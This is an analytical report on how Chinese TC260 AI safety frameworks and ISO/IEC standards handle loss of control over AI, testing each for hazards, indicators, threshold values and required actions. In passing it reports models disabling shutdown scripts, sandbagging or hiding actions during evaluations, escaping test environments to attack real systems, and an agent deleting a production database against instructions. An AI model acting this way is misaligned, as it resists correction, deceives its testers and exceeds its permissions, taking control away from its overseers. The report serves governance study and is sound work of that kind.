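# AI loss-of-control red lines in state-directed and consensus standard-setting

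## Named risks, thresholds and the bodies that write standards

Loss of control over artificial intelligence is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system whose actions matter. The bodies that write guidance and standards for AI vary widely in how much attention they give this risk. In China, preventing loss of control is one of the five governing principles in the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards. The framework also states that AI must always remain under human control. ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894, two international standards from 2023 on how an organisation should manage AI and its risks, barely address the subject.

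The contrast may arise because many countries have to agree on an international standard and will find it hard to agree on anything alarming, whereas a committee under a Chinese regulator can publish whatever the regulator approves. But this explanation combines two separate claims, and it relies on the assumption that the Chinese text does more than name the danger.

### What counts as loss of control

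"Loss of control" has no settled definition. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, looked for one in the AI literature and then in older industries that use the same words. Aviation authorities mean, among other things, an aircraft that leaves its intended flight path. Nuclear regulators can mean a runaway chain reaction or a mislaid radioactive source. The study fell back on two definitions that came out of wide consultation, which differ. The definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models covers risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The definition in the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science by a large international group of experts, requires that the systems be outside anyone's control "with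 no clear path to regaining control".

The difference affects how ordinary accidents are classified. A coding system recently wiped a production database despite instructions to change nothing. This is arguably already loss of control under the European wording, but it is not under the other, because people easily regained control.

To sort such cases, the team read 130 works from academia, think tanks and governments. It found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four official or expert definitions, and kept the 12 detailed enough to estimate economic damage. The team used economic damage as a proxy for severity (how many people an event harms and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun). The taxonomy has three degrees. A Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage, and containing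 it is possible but difficult and perhaps very costly. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be, with human extinction as the main example. Eight of the 12 scenarios are Bounded and four are Strict. None is a Deviation, so the team infers that writers on the subject do not have minor mishaps in mind.

Stix and colleagues set the line between Deviation and Bounded at about $1.4 billion. The figure is a $1 billion threshold, adjusted for inflation, from the 2011 US Strategic National Risk Assessment, in which the Department of Homeland Security and other agencies counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached that amount. The least costly of the 12 scenarios costs about $30 billion, so any line between $1.4 billion and $30 billion would have sorted them the same way. The team also used a single cost estimate for both severity and persistence,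 so both axes of its graph show the same number. Stix and colleagues say that none of their boundaries is exact, and the taxonomy is best treated as a vocabulary.

A vocabulary for degrees of loss of control is useful because people slide between them without noticing. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks largely on their own, escaped their confines and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Under the European wording, that was a failure to direct a model. In Apollo's scheme, it was a Deviation unless the damage exceeded about a billion dollars. Within one short principle, TC260 moves from agents whose behaviour runs out of control to human control over AI in general.

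### A four-part test

A threshold is a measurable value at which a risk counts as unacceptable or a duty begins. A red line is a limit that, when crossed, must trigger a ban, a halt or some other fixed response. Many limits are both, but either can exist alone. The American figure of $1 billion is a threshold but not a red line. Officials classify an event as national once losses pass that figure, but Stix and colleagues report no response that has to follow. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (2026) lists a ban on developing superintelligence among the ideas under discussion in the US Congress. Such a ban would be a red line, but it would have no threshold until somebody settled how to measure superintelligence.

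Older technologies show what a complete limit contains. For a pressure vessel, such as the compressed-air tank in a car workshop, the hazard is that the tank bursts. The indicator is the pressure inside, which anyone can read off a gauge. The value is the maximum that the maker stamped on the plate, say 10 bar. The required action is that a relief valve opens at that pressure, and that the workshop takes the tank out of use if the valve sticks. Any text about a danger can be checked for the same four parts.

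The warning that compressed air can burst a tank is true, and useful to someone who has never thought about it, but an inspector cannot hold a workshop to it. The mechanic also needs a gauge, a pressure limit such as 10 bar, and an instruction for what to do at that limit. A text can therefore pass the first part of the test by naming a hazard, and fail the other three by giving no measure, value or action. TC260's principle on loss of control, read by itself, comes close to this. It names the hazard and calls for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, but it contains no measure or value, so a developer cannot tell from it when to respond.

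The pressure in a tank rises before the tank bursts, whereas economic damage comes afterwards. An economic loss figure can therefore classify past events but cannot trigger a halt in time. For AI, the natural early indicator would be a model's capabilities, such as whether it can copy itself to other machines or deceive its testers. Stix and colleagues found no agreement on which capabilities and tendencies would make loss of control possible, which smaller skills make them up, or at what level any of them becomes dangerous. In July 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still listed loss-of-control risk assessment under its own heading among the research problems.

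Apollo avoids this problem by restricting the setting in which people deploy the system, the tools and resources it can reach, and the permissions it holds, rather than its capabilities. Such limits can pass the four-part test without a capability score. Suppose a rule forbids operators to give an AI agent write access to a power grid's control system. The indicator is the agent's list of permissions, the value is zero, and the action is to refuse the deployment. So although the unfinished science is a good reason to have no capability thresholds, it is a weaker reason to have no thresholds at all.

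### Who writes the texts

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are private institutions that publish technical standards for worldwide use. Their joint subcommittee on AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), produced both of the standards named above. Its members are national bodies, each representing one country with an equal vote. SC 42 works by consensus, which in ISO and IEC means general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, without sustained opposition on substantial issues.

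*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), a policy brief on how government testing institutes could join this work, lists SC 42's output as documents on concepts and terminology, the robustness of neural networks, and risk management. It sorts standards by purpose: shared terms, processes and management, measurement and product testing, and interfaces between systems. A limit like the one on the workshop tank belongs with measurement and product testing. ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 cover processes and management, which by 2024 were getting more attention after years of work on terminology. Most of the effort concerned AI in general, and little of it dealt specifically with the safety of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

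The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the senior body on the Chinese side. Sheehan and Singer (2025) call it the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment. TC260 works under the CAC's guidance and formulates many of China's technical standards for AI. The Standardization Administration of China and the State Administration for Market Regulation, which rank above TC260, issue formal national standards. In April 2025 they issued one on the safety of generative AI services, which took effect that November. TC260 put the text on its website, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it into English as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025).

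### Framework, standard, law

The documents these bodies produce differ widely in how binding they are. TC260 uses "framework" to mean voluntary guidance. Sheehan and Singer compare it with the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but they expect Chinese officials to turn their guidance into binding rules much faster.

A voluntary standard sets out requirements or recommendations that an organisation can adopt and claim to meet. China marks its voluntary national standards GB/T. ISO and IEC standards are also voluntary, though lawmakers can make one binding by referring to it in regulation. China's mandatory standards are marked GB, and nobody may lawfully sell a product or service that fails one. China has begun to draft a mandatory standard for the safety of AI agents, which would be the first of its kind in the world, according to Brian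 Tse, head of the research group Concordia AI (The Standard, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, 2026). A law comes from a legislature and can create duties and penalties directly. California's Senate Bill 53, for instance, requires frontier developers to identify and report safety incidents, including loss of control. China has no general AI law, although a senior Foreign Ministry official said in August 2026 that research towards broader legislation was speeding up.

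Some documents are hard to classify this way. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planner and the industry ministry issued a text on AI agents that identifies "operational loss of control" as a security risk. The Straits Times called it guidelines, while The Standard, in another version of the same Reuters story, called it policy and then rules.

A document's force is also separate from how it performs on the four-part test. A legislature can name a hazard without attaching a number to it, and a committee can put a precise number in a voluntary standard. Formal status does not guarantee that a document has an effect, either. CSET doubts that officials can enforce the stricter parts of the generative AI standard while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

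### The claim, in two halves

Governments and companies both have a role in the Chinese and ISO texts, so it would be misleading to call the first state products and the second industry products. Countries hold the votes in bodies like ISO, which are often described as "industry-led and consensus-driven". China's vote belongs to the Standardization Administration, a government agency, while the American seat belongs to a private non-profit organisation. Companies also help to write the Chinese frameworks. TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, and according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) it drew on a state cyberspace academy, a technical centre of the CAC, research institutes and businesses. OhmyNews, a Korean outlet, puts the number of participating organisations at 26. The acknowledgements for version 2.0, a year earlier, included Alibaba and Huawei. Since company engineers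 take part in both processes, any procedural difference that matters probably lies in who can stop a text.

The claim to test, then, is that consensus voting filters out catastrophic thresholds and that a state body can simply declare them. Either part could be false even if the other is true.

There is at least an informed expectation that consensus rules keep safety thresholds out of standards. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* compares possible groupings of countries for work on frontier safety. It rates a group as broad as SC 42 high on legitimacy but low on responsiveness and expertise, and considers it suited to standards such as shared methods for interpretability, the study of how models work inside. It assigns safety thresholds for frontier models to a smaller group of like-minded governments, because thresholds reflect risk appetite and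 values. This is a judgement about which forum suits which task, not a record of a ballot. Evidence that the rules filter out thresholds would be a threshold that somebody proposed and that was dropped after objections, or signs that people held back from proposing one because they expected objections. If nobody wanted a threshold, the voting rules don't explain its absence. The European code and the International AI Safety Report also count against the simplest version of the idea, since both define loss of control and both came out of consensus-building, although neither had to pass an ISO ballot.

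The second half needs a Chinese text that passes more than the first part of the test. TC260 has declared the hazard, but the introduction to its principles leaves the norms for catastrophic AI risk as something to study, and its Chinese phrase for them means norms based on consensus.

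## What China's three AI safety frameworks say about loss of control

TC260 has released a version of its framework each September from 2024 to 2026, during China's national cybersecurity week. Every version contains a passage on AI that escapes human control. The passage became more prominent and detailed over that period, but this does not necessarily bring it closer to a limit that a developer could apply. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and Sheehan and Singer note that TC260 translates it as "safety" throughout version 2.0. This helps to explain why a safety framework covers runaway AI, illegal content and foreign export controls together.

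### Version 1.0: the last of 26 risks

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists 26 risks, half of them inherent in the technology and half arising from its use. The last is that AI becomes uncontrollable in the future. In this scenario, AI acquires outside resources on its own, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries to seize control from humans. The framework classes this as an ethical risk, along with discrimination and the disruption of traditional social order.

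The official English translation of the 2024 version says "there is a risk of" these outcomes. A Reuters report carried by The Straits Times uses the more guarded phrase "could not be ruled out". That hedge probably comes from the Chinese original, since an English translation of the 2025 version has it too. Someone who compared the official 2024 English with a newspaper's translation of the 2025 version might conclude that TC260 had become less certain, when its wording on this point had probably stayed the same.

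Version 1.0 closes with a table matching risks to remedies. The only technical remedy it lists for uncontrollable AI is that systems in key sectors, such as government departments and critical information infrastructure, should have efficient emergency controls. This would help a power company whose scheduling software fails, but it does little about a model that starts to copy itself inside its developer's laboratory, which may have no connection to a key sector.

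TC260's advice on human control is for users in the same sectors, who should keep AI under human authorisation, avoid relying on it completely for decisions, record when staff overrule it, and be able to switch quickly to manual methods after an accident. A hospital that follows this advice can keep treating patients when its diagnostic system breaks down. However, the advice assumes that a system can do no harm once staff stop using it. Developers would be the first to encounter a system that could, but the ten guidelines for them don't mention self-replication or resistance to shutdown. The closest guideline calls for reliable alignment methods, which make a model's behaviour fit human values, so that ethical risks stay controllable.

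Version 1.0 uses the word "threshold", but not in connection with loss of control. TC260 recommends registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities have reached "a certain threshold", and requiring them to have safety protection at every stage from design to maintenance. The recommendation includes an indicator and an action but no threshold value. Because reasoning capacity, unlike computing capacity, has no standard unit, a regulator would have to choose a test for it before setting a value.

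### Version 2.0: a leap and a new principle

By September 2025 TC260 had rewritten the scenario. In the China Daily article *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, Jiang (2025) translates the new passage, in which TC260 considers it possible that AI will make sudden "leaps" in intelligence beyond anyone's expectations, then acquire resources, replicate, become self-aware and compete with humanity for control. The list of behaviours is almost unchanged from 2024, but the leap is new and matters for setting limits. If a model's abilities can jump between two tests, a tester may find it well under the limit one month and far past it the next.

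A way to stop the system is useful in that situation because it can work even if nobody predicted the jump. Version 2.0 includes two, circuit breakers and one-click control, which Sheehan and Singer report are meant for "extreme situations". An electrical circuit breaker trips at a set current, but the passage they quote gives no comparable threshold, so whoever installs the breaker has to decide what counts as extreme. One-click control works only if a person notices the problem in time and the system responds to the command.

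A new appendix on trustworthy AI lists human control first. It recommends a human control system at the critical stages of an AI system, so that people keep the final decision. This is easy to apply to a system that makes one decision at a time, such as whether to approve a loan. It is harder to apply to an agent that takes hundreds of small steps an hour, because somebody has to choose which steps are critical.

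TC260 also added a fifth governing principle, on trusted application and preventing loss of control, to the four in version 1.0. Chinese experts treated this as the main change. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called it a "major leap" in the logic of governance, according to Jiang. He saw the aim as having moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control, and ultimately to protecting national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who specialises in cybersecurity, read the principle as a guard against runaway risks to human survival and development. He also wrote that version 2.0 had brought existential risks, such as AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction and uncontrollable AI behaviour, into policy.

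Both readings overstate how much the content changed. Version 1.0 already named uncontrollable AI and AI-assisted weapons, and told users in key sectors to keep AI under human control. But the readings are right that the idea gained standing, rising from a list item and advice to some users to a principle for the whole framework. The CAC published Wang's commentary on its website, so it is good evidence of what the regulator wanted people to notice and weaker evidence of an independent judgement. Sheehan and Singer find such expert explainers useful for seeing how influential scholars interpret the text, but an imperfect guide to how officials will apply it.

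Version 2.0 also uses "loss of control" in the heading of a risk about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, where it refers to people losing control of knowledge rather than of an AI system. TC260 explains, in Jiang's translation, that developers train models on broad data that may include the basics of such weapons. Some systems also use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while it composes an answer. Terrorists could use either to learn how to design, make and use a weapon. The model may do exactly what its users ask, which is part of the danger. Version 1.0 used the phrase for a third kind of risk, in which systems in finance, energy or transport fail after misuse or an attack. The number of times the phrase appears would therefore be a poor measure of how much attention TC260 gives to AI that people cannot stop.

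Version 2.0 comes closer to a usable limit in its remedy for the weapons risk than in anything it says on runaway AI. It recommends, in almost the same words as version 1.0, that developers exclude sensitive data about these weapons from training. This implies a limit of zero and a specific action, removing the data, though developers would still need a definition of "sensitive". But Sheehan and Singer read the framework's explanation of the risk as perhaps the most detailed acknowledgement by the Chinese government that modern training inevitably takes in knowledge with both civilian and military uses. If that is so, developers can aim for zero but are unlikely to reach it.

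Geopolitechs' commentary *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes version 1.0 as a declaration and version 2.0 as an instruction manual. As evidence, it cites more than 30 measures across the life cycle of an AI system, including rolling a model back to an earlier version. But version 1.0 already had 35 guidelines, one of which covered rollback for commercial products. The contrast is more accurate for stopping mechanisms and risk grading.

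### Five grades of risk

Version 1.0 mentioned grading only as a concept, but Version 2.0 has a scheme. SESEC, a project that places a European standardisation expert in China, summarises it in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The scheme uses the application scenario, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of its use to assign one of five risk levels: low, moderate, considerable, major or extremely serious. A chatbot that helps a dozen people write emails would presumably rank near the bottom, and the same model in the control room of a national grid much higher.

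How much higher depends on boundaries that no published account gives. SESEC names the levels and factors but gives no figures. Sheehan and Singer call the scheme relatively high-level and a little bureaucratic, and report that its drafters want sector regulators to adapt it to their own fields. The CAC's announcement, in Geopolitechs' translation, refers only to "exploring risk grading methods". Ten days after the release, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading, which suggests the framework had not settled the boundaries.

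Version 3.0 keeps the grading scheme. In its principle on agile governance, TC260 repeats the three factors and adds that measures should match the grade. OhmyNews also reports five grades in this version, with detailed rules for each industry to follow, and mentions no numbers. The contents page allots three pages of the Chinese text to the grading principles and nine to managing risks from agents. These accounts would probably have quoted a figure separating a major risk from an extremely serious one, so its absence suggests, but does not prove, that neither version has one. Without thresholds like the wind speeds that define storm categories, the five grades establish only that some risks are worse than others.

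Even with numbers, the factors would measure loss-of-control risk poorly. Two of the three describe how people use a system, and a model can escape before anyone uses it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were under evaluation and had no customers or application in the ordinary sense, so only their level of intelligence would have raised their grade. A scheme that averaged the three factors could rate such a system below a widely used customer-service bot, unless the intelligence factor alone were enough for the top grade.

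The grades sort systems and uses, so they also don't show how the risks compare with each other. Sheehan and Singer see how the Communist Party ranks the nearly thirty risks in version 2.0 as a key question. Control of politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns, and they think this emphasis is unlikely to change. They interpret the greater attention to weapons, open-source models and loss of control as an attempt to think ahead about large risks. According to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, Brian Tse of Concordia AI says Chinese and American experts largely agree on what the risks are but differ in how they frame and prioritise them.

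Version 3.0 makes the question harder to answer because its list is still broad. OhmyNews contrasts it with the debate in the US Congress, which focuses on how powerful a model is. The Chinese list also includes threats to state ideology, the erosion of cultural diversity and the interruption of chip supplies by foreign export controls. An item's position doesn't indicate its importance either. Uncontrollable AI came last among the risks in version 1.0, and human control came first among the trustworthy AI principles a year later, but TC260 ranked neither list.

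### Version 3.0: from scenario to reported behaviour

In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 writes that AI already shows signs of accelerating itself, as models learn, optimise and recursively improve on their own. The committee calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of this development will outrun human foresight and control. In version 1.0, it called for timely measures against threats to national security, the public interest and individual rights. Version 3.0 adds risks to the survival and development of humanity.

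The larger change is in the catalogue of risks, which now lists unexpected behaviour under model safety. To finish a task, a model may break rules, obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get around safety protections. It may also deceive its testers, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. Acquiring outside resources, which was part of the speculative future in version 1.0, is now classed as a model fault, in the same group as made-up answers and vulnerability to malicious prompts.

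A box beside this item summarises reports from industry. After users told them to shut down, some models changed or disabled the shutdown script and carried on. Others recognised that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done, to get a more favourable assessment. Some exploited flaws in a test environment to break out and intrude on real systems in order to raise their scores, a pattern that resembles the Hugging Face incident. TC260 names no models or companies in the box and does not say how often these behaviours occurred.

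Behaviour like this undermines capability thresholds, because a model that hides its abilities will test below the limit whatever it can really do. TC260 recognises the problem, listing the validity of safety evaluations among the things at stake, together with whether people can control and interrupt a system. Interruptibility would make a good indicator. A tester could give a model a thousand shutdown commands and count how many it obeyed, and a rule could forbid release after a single refusal. Such a rule would have all four parts of a complete limit, but the item and its box supply only the hazard and a basis for the indicator.

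Some of the same behaviour also appears under cybersecurity. An agent with a legitimate task may form the intention to attack, carry out the attack itself and, in a severe case, cause widespread incidents without warning. Two weeks before the release, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, had called for particular vigilance about this. Wang cited frontier models that get past test environments and attack real production systems, Outlook India reports. In other passages, TC260 still treats escape from human control as a derivative risk, the class for AI's effects on society, the environment and culture. It therefore treats the hazard as both a present fault in models and a more distant danger to society.

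The rule that AI must always remain under human control matches words Xi Jinping used at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, The Straits Times reports. The appendix on agents is more practical. According to OhmyNews, it asks operators to give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, have a person approve high-risk operations, and revoke credentials and clear leftover processes when they retire the agent. An inspector could verify most of this from logs. The approach resembles Apollo's idea of restricting what a system can reach instead of measuring what it can do. Its weak point is again a definition, in this case of "high-risk".

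### The four-part test

The table applies the test only to each version's passages on loss of control over AI systems themselves, not to those on weapons. "Partly" means that a text has something a regulator could develop into the missing part.

| Version | Names the hazard? | Gives an indicator? | Sets a value? | Requires an action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | Yes: AI that acquires resources, copies itself and seeks control | Partly: computing and reasoning capacity, for registration only | No: "a certain threshold" | Partly: emergency controls in key sectors; registration |
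| 2.0 (2025) | Yes: the same, after a sudden leap in intelligence | Partly: intelligence, application and scale | None in published accounts; five named levels | Partly: circuit breakers, one-click control, human final decision |
| 3.0 (2026) | Yes: the same concern, plus reported resistance to shutdown and deception of testers | Partly: observable behaviours; the three grading factors | None in the principles, the item on model behaviour or press accounts of the grades | Partly: monitoring, early warning and emergency response; human approval of agents' high-risk operations |

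No version earns a full "yes" for action, because all three are non-binding guidance and none ties a particular response to a particular measurement. Wen Yuheng, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in a television interview that although version 3.0 is not mandatory, regulators can use it as a ruler to measure companies (杭州网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). That is plausible for practices such as human approval, which a company either has or lacks, but measuring the severity of a risk would require a defined scale.

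### Criteria left to later agreement

TC260 plans to study consensus norms for catastrophic AI risks, an aim that does not appear in the corresponding list in version 1.0. The Chinese word for "norms", *zhunze*, can also mean criteria or principles, and TC260 translates it as "principles" in the title of its appendix on trustworthy AI. The study could therefore achieve its aim by producing more principles without any numerical thresholds.

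The clause does not specify who has to agree, but the surrounding principles suggest international agreement. One calls for countries to align their governance rules and technical standards, with the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization as a platform, and to form a global framework with broad consensus as early as possible. The principle on loss of control also calls for international consensus. TC260 can publish a framework without a ballot of national bodies, yet it left the criteria for the worst risks to agreement with others. This is direct evidence against the idea that a state body will simply declare such limits, though it does not show that TC260 lacked the power to do so.

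TC260 gives no reason for waiting. It may want to protect AI innovation, which the same introduction makes the first priority. A limit that bound only Chinese developers would hold them back while foreign rivals carried on, but an agreed limit would bind everyone. Fixed limits may also not suit the method. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen says that the goal in balancing safety and innovation is not a fixed point, and that the level of protection should follow the specific risks that emerge as the technology develops. Regulators who took that view would treat any number as provisional, even one that other countries had accepted.

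## What ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 say and what they leave to the user

TC260 has left the criteria for catastrophic AI risk to later agreement, whereas SC 42, in ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894, leaves them to each organisation that uses the standards. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard. It sets requirements for an organisation's processes rather than its product's performance, and an outside auditor can certify that the organisation meets them. ISO/IEC 23894 gives only recommendations for managing risk.

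### Applying ISO/IEC 42001

Suppose a software company that sells an AI agent to maintain its customers' servers wants a certificate. It has to follow the rules in ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023).

The company first identifies its role, the internal and external issues that affect its work, and the requirements of customers, regulators and other interested parties. It then sets and records the scope of its management system, which can be narrower than the company. Where an organisation belongs to a larger entity, "organisation" in the standard refers only to the part inside the scope. The company could therefore certify the server agent and leave out the laboratory that trains its next model.

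Next the company sets risk criteria, which it will use to judge whether a risk is acceptable. Clause 6.1.1 requires every organisation to have such criteria but supplies none. One note refers readers to ISO/IEC 23894 and to ISO/IEC 38507, a governance standard, for help in deciding how much risk they are willing to take. Another leaves each organisation to adopt a view of risk that suits its context. The company might decide that an hour's outage for a hundred customers is unacceptable and write nothing about an agent that copies itself to machines it has no permission to use.

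In the risk assessment, the company identifies risks, estimates their consequences and, where applicable, their realistic likelihood, gives each risk a level and compares it with the criteria. It has to consider consequences for individuals and societies as well as for itself. But under clause 6.1.2 it starts from risks that help or hinder its AI objectives, and it chooses those objectives too. If they concern uptime and response times, the company will probably list a runaway agent as a cause of outages and not as a danger in its own right.

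The impact assessment is wider, covering what the development, provision or use of a company's AI could do to individuals, groups and societies. The company must take the results into account in its risk assessment. Catastrophic harm is most likely to come up in the impact assessment. However, every impact assessment is only required to determine the consequences of deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse. A company that followed this list closely could miss an escape during evaluation, like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

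The company then chooses controls. In this standard a control is any measure that maintains or modifies a risk, such as a rule that a person must approve deletions. The company compares its chosen controls with the reference list in Annex A to check that it hasn't overlooked a necessary one. It must justify each inclusion and exclusion in a statement of applicability, and it can justify an exclusion on the ground that its own risk assessment showed no need for the control. Designated managers approve the plan and accept the remaining risk. An omission in the criteria can affect every later step, because a risk that no criterion rules out may need no control.

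Finally, the company audits itself, its top management reviews the system, and an outside auditor decides on the certificate. Schellman, a firm that sells ISO 42001 assessments, expects a certified system to include a process for assessing likelihood and impact and for comparing risks with criteria. An auditor can object if the process is missing or if the company ignored it, but clause 6.1 does not specify how strict the criteria must be. A company that halts its agent after a single unauthorised copy and one that tolerates ten a month could both pass.

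The standard limits this freedom by requiring the company's AI policy to include a commitment to meet applicable requirements. A note also lists laws that prohibit certain uses of AI among the outside issues an organisation may need to consider. If a legislature banned AI agents from the control systems of power grids, a certified company would have to build that ban into its own management system. ISO/IEC 42001 can therefore require a company to follow a red line set by someone else. The European committee CEN approved ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) as a European standard on 13 March 2026 without modifying the text, so it added no red line of its own. Standards bodies in 34 countries had to adopt the European standard by September 2026.

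### Applying ISO/IEC 23894

ISO/IEC 23894 came out in February 2023, ten months before 42001. The European edition, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2024), has the same text. SC 42 wrote 23894 as a supplement to ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, and kept the same order of clauses. Where AI raised nothing new, as with the principle that each organisation should customise its risk management, SC 42 referred back to ISO 31000.

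In an organisation that follows the guidance, the governing body, such as a board of directors, defines the overall risk appetite and delegates identifying, assessing and treating risks to management. Managers then study the organisation's surroundings, including AI laws and guidelines from regulators and standards bodies. For a Chinese developer, these would include TC260's framework. Managers also draw up an inventory of where the organisation develops or uses AI, because they can't control systems they don't know about. After that they define risk criteria, assess and treat the risks, and keep monitoring them.

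The advice on criteria consists largely of questions for the organisation to answer. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led comparison of company safety policies with risk standards, summarises the advice: an organisation should consider how it will define and measure consequences and likelihood, determine the level of a risk, keep its measurements consistent, and treat several risks in combination.

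Even the word "risk" leaves room for choice. In ISO 31000 it covers both good and bad deviations from an organisation's objectives. ISO/IEC 23894 notes that other standards, such as those on safety, count only bad deviations, and that the difference often causes confusion. The difference matters for catastrophic harm because a board that weighs gains against losses can accept a small chance of disaster for a large enough gain, unless it has decided beforehand that no gain will justify certain outcomes.

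The annexes include a list of risk sources, the features of a system or its setting from which risks can arise. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, an article by the American standards institute, gives the seven headings:

- complexity of the environment
- lack of transparency and explainability
- level of automation
- machine learning
- system hardware
- the system life cycle
- technology readiness

The contents list in Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023) shows that ISO/IEC 42001 has the same seven headings in its own annex.

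### Loss of control in the two texts

The level of automation is the listed risk source closest to loss of control. A system that acts without waiting for a person gives people less time to notice a mistake and stop it. But a risk source is a cause, and an organisation still has to work out what it might lead to. ANSI opens its article by warning that people can no longer fully understand, predict or control increasingly complex AI systems, yet the risk sources it then lists from the standard do not include loss of control.

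The scope, definitions and risk clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 do not mention people losing control of an AI system. The nearest passage, in the introduction, says that systems that keep learning, and so change their behaviour during use, need special consideration. ISO/IEC 23894 acknowledges that some AI technologies are unpredictable and suggests that stakeholders can advise on where a system needs human oversight. None of these passages names loss of control as a hazard.

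Both standards often use the word "control", which could mislead someone searching for it. In 42001 it means a safeguard, and in 23894 it means an organisation's ability to influence or restrict activities that create risk. A later SC 42 document, which is about control over AI systems, explains that the meaning in 23894 is different. Control over AI systems is therefore nearly absent from the two standards, but not from SC 42's work as a whole.

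### Handing control back

That document is ISO/IEC's TS 8200, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024). The project began in August 2021 (ISO/IEC, 2024), and SC 42 published the text in April 2024, five months before TC260 released version 1.0 of its framework. TS 8200 defines a system's safe state partly by the absence of loss of control, and it defines an "out of control state" as one in which a system "cannot listen for or execute feasible control instructions". Consensus rules therefore did not stop SC 42 from describing loss of control in a single system.

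To be controllable under the specification, a system must be able to show its state to a controller, and it must accept and carry out the controller's instructions. Control passes from one controller to another at control points, such as switches or software functions. Suppose the server agent is about to delete the wrong files. An operator sees this and takes over the deletion function (engagement, in SC 42's terms), and the previous controller, whether a person or a system, releases it (disengagement). The transfer changes only who has control, so the operator still has to order the agent to stop. If the agent does not reach the intended state, a reset may return it to its earlier state, and the operator can try again.

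According to the introduction, a transfer should ideally happen within reasonable limits of time, space, energy and complexity. The designer decides what is reasonable, since a second might be too long for a car and an hour might be fine for a loan application. Clause 7 contains requirements and a scale of levels for controllability, and clause 9 covers tests. A regulator or customer could use the scale to demand a minimum level, which would turn part of the specification into a limit.

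TS 8200 differs from a limit on catastrophic loss of control in three ways. It covers whether somebody can take over a system but doesn't specify when they must. The controller can be another machine, so a system may satisfy both conditions without a person in charge. The definition also ignores scale. A robot vacuum cleaner that no longer responds to its stop button is in an out of control state, and so is a model that has copied itself across the internet and ignores every command. In Apollo Research's taxonomy, the first would be at most a Deviation, while the second could be Bounded or Strict loss of control.

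The specification also fits a broken system better than a deceptive one. SC 42 lists interrupted communication, system defects, limited resources and security problems as causes of an out of control state, though the list is open. The controllability conditions depend on the system showing its state accurately. A model that conceals its state, as some did in the reports that TC260 summarised, defeats the first condition. A model that alters its shutdown script, as others did, defeats the second. It also undermines the design, because SC 42 treats the AI and its means of control as separate systems, and that separation protects people only if the AI cannot alter the controls.

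SC 42 recognises that nobody can determine in advance everything a deep learning model might output. Current frontier models are built with deep learning, so they may always have states that their designers have not identified. Because the specification counts uncertain states as unsafe, a strict reading would make it hard for a developer to show that any frontier model is always in a safe state.

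### Thresholds in impact assessments

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), or ISO/IEC 42005, gives guidance on the impact assessment that 42001 requires. Clause 5.7 covers setting thresholds for sensitive uses, restricted uses and impact scales. It is in a chapter on how an organisation develops its own assessment process, which suggests that the organisation sets the thresholds. A company could use the clause to bar its AI agents from any access to a power grid.

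Nothing in the document's introduction would prompt an assessor to consider loss of control. SC 42 mentions harmful, unfair or discriminatory outcomes, environmental damage and unwanted job losses there. The document also has an annex that classifies harms and benefits, and a section on system failures and foreseeable misuse, so an assessor who was already worried about loss of control would have a place to record it.

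### What the Oxford comparison found on thresholds

Ziosi and colleagues compared the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and related safety standards. They mostly left out ISO/IEC 42001 because it covers a whole management system, of which risk management is only one component.

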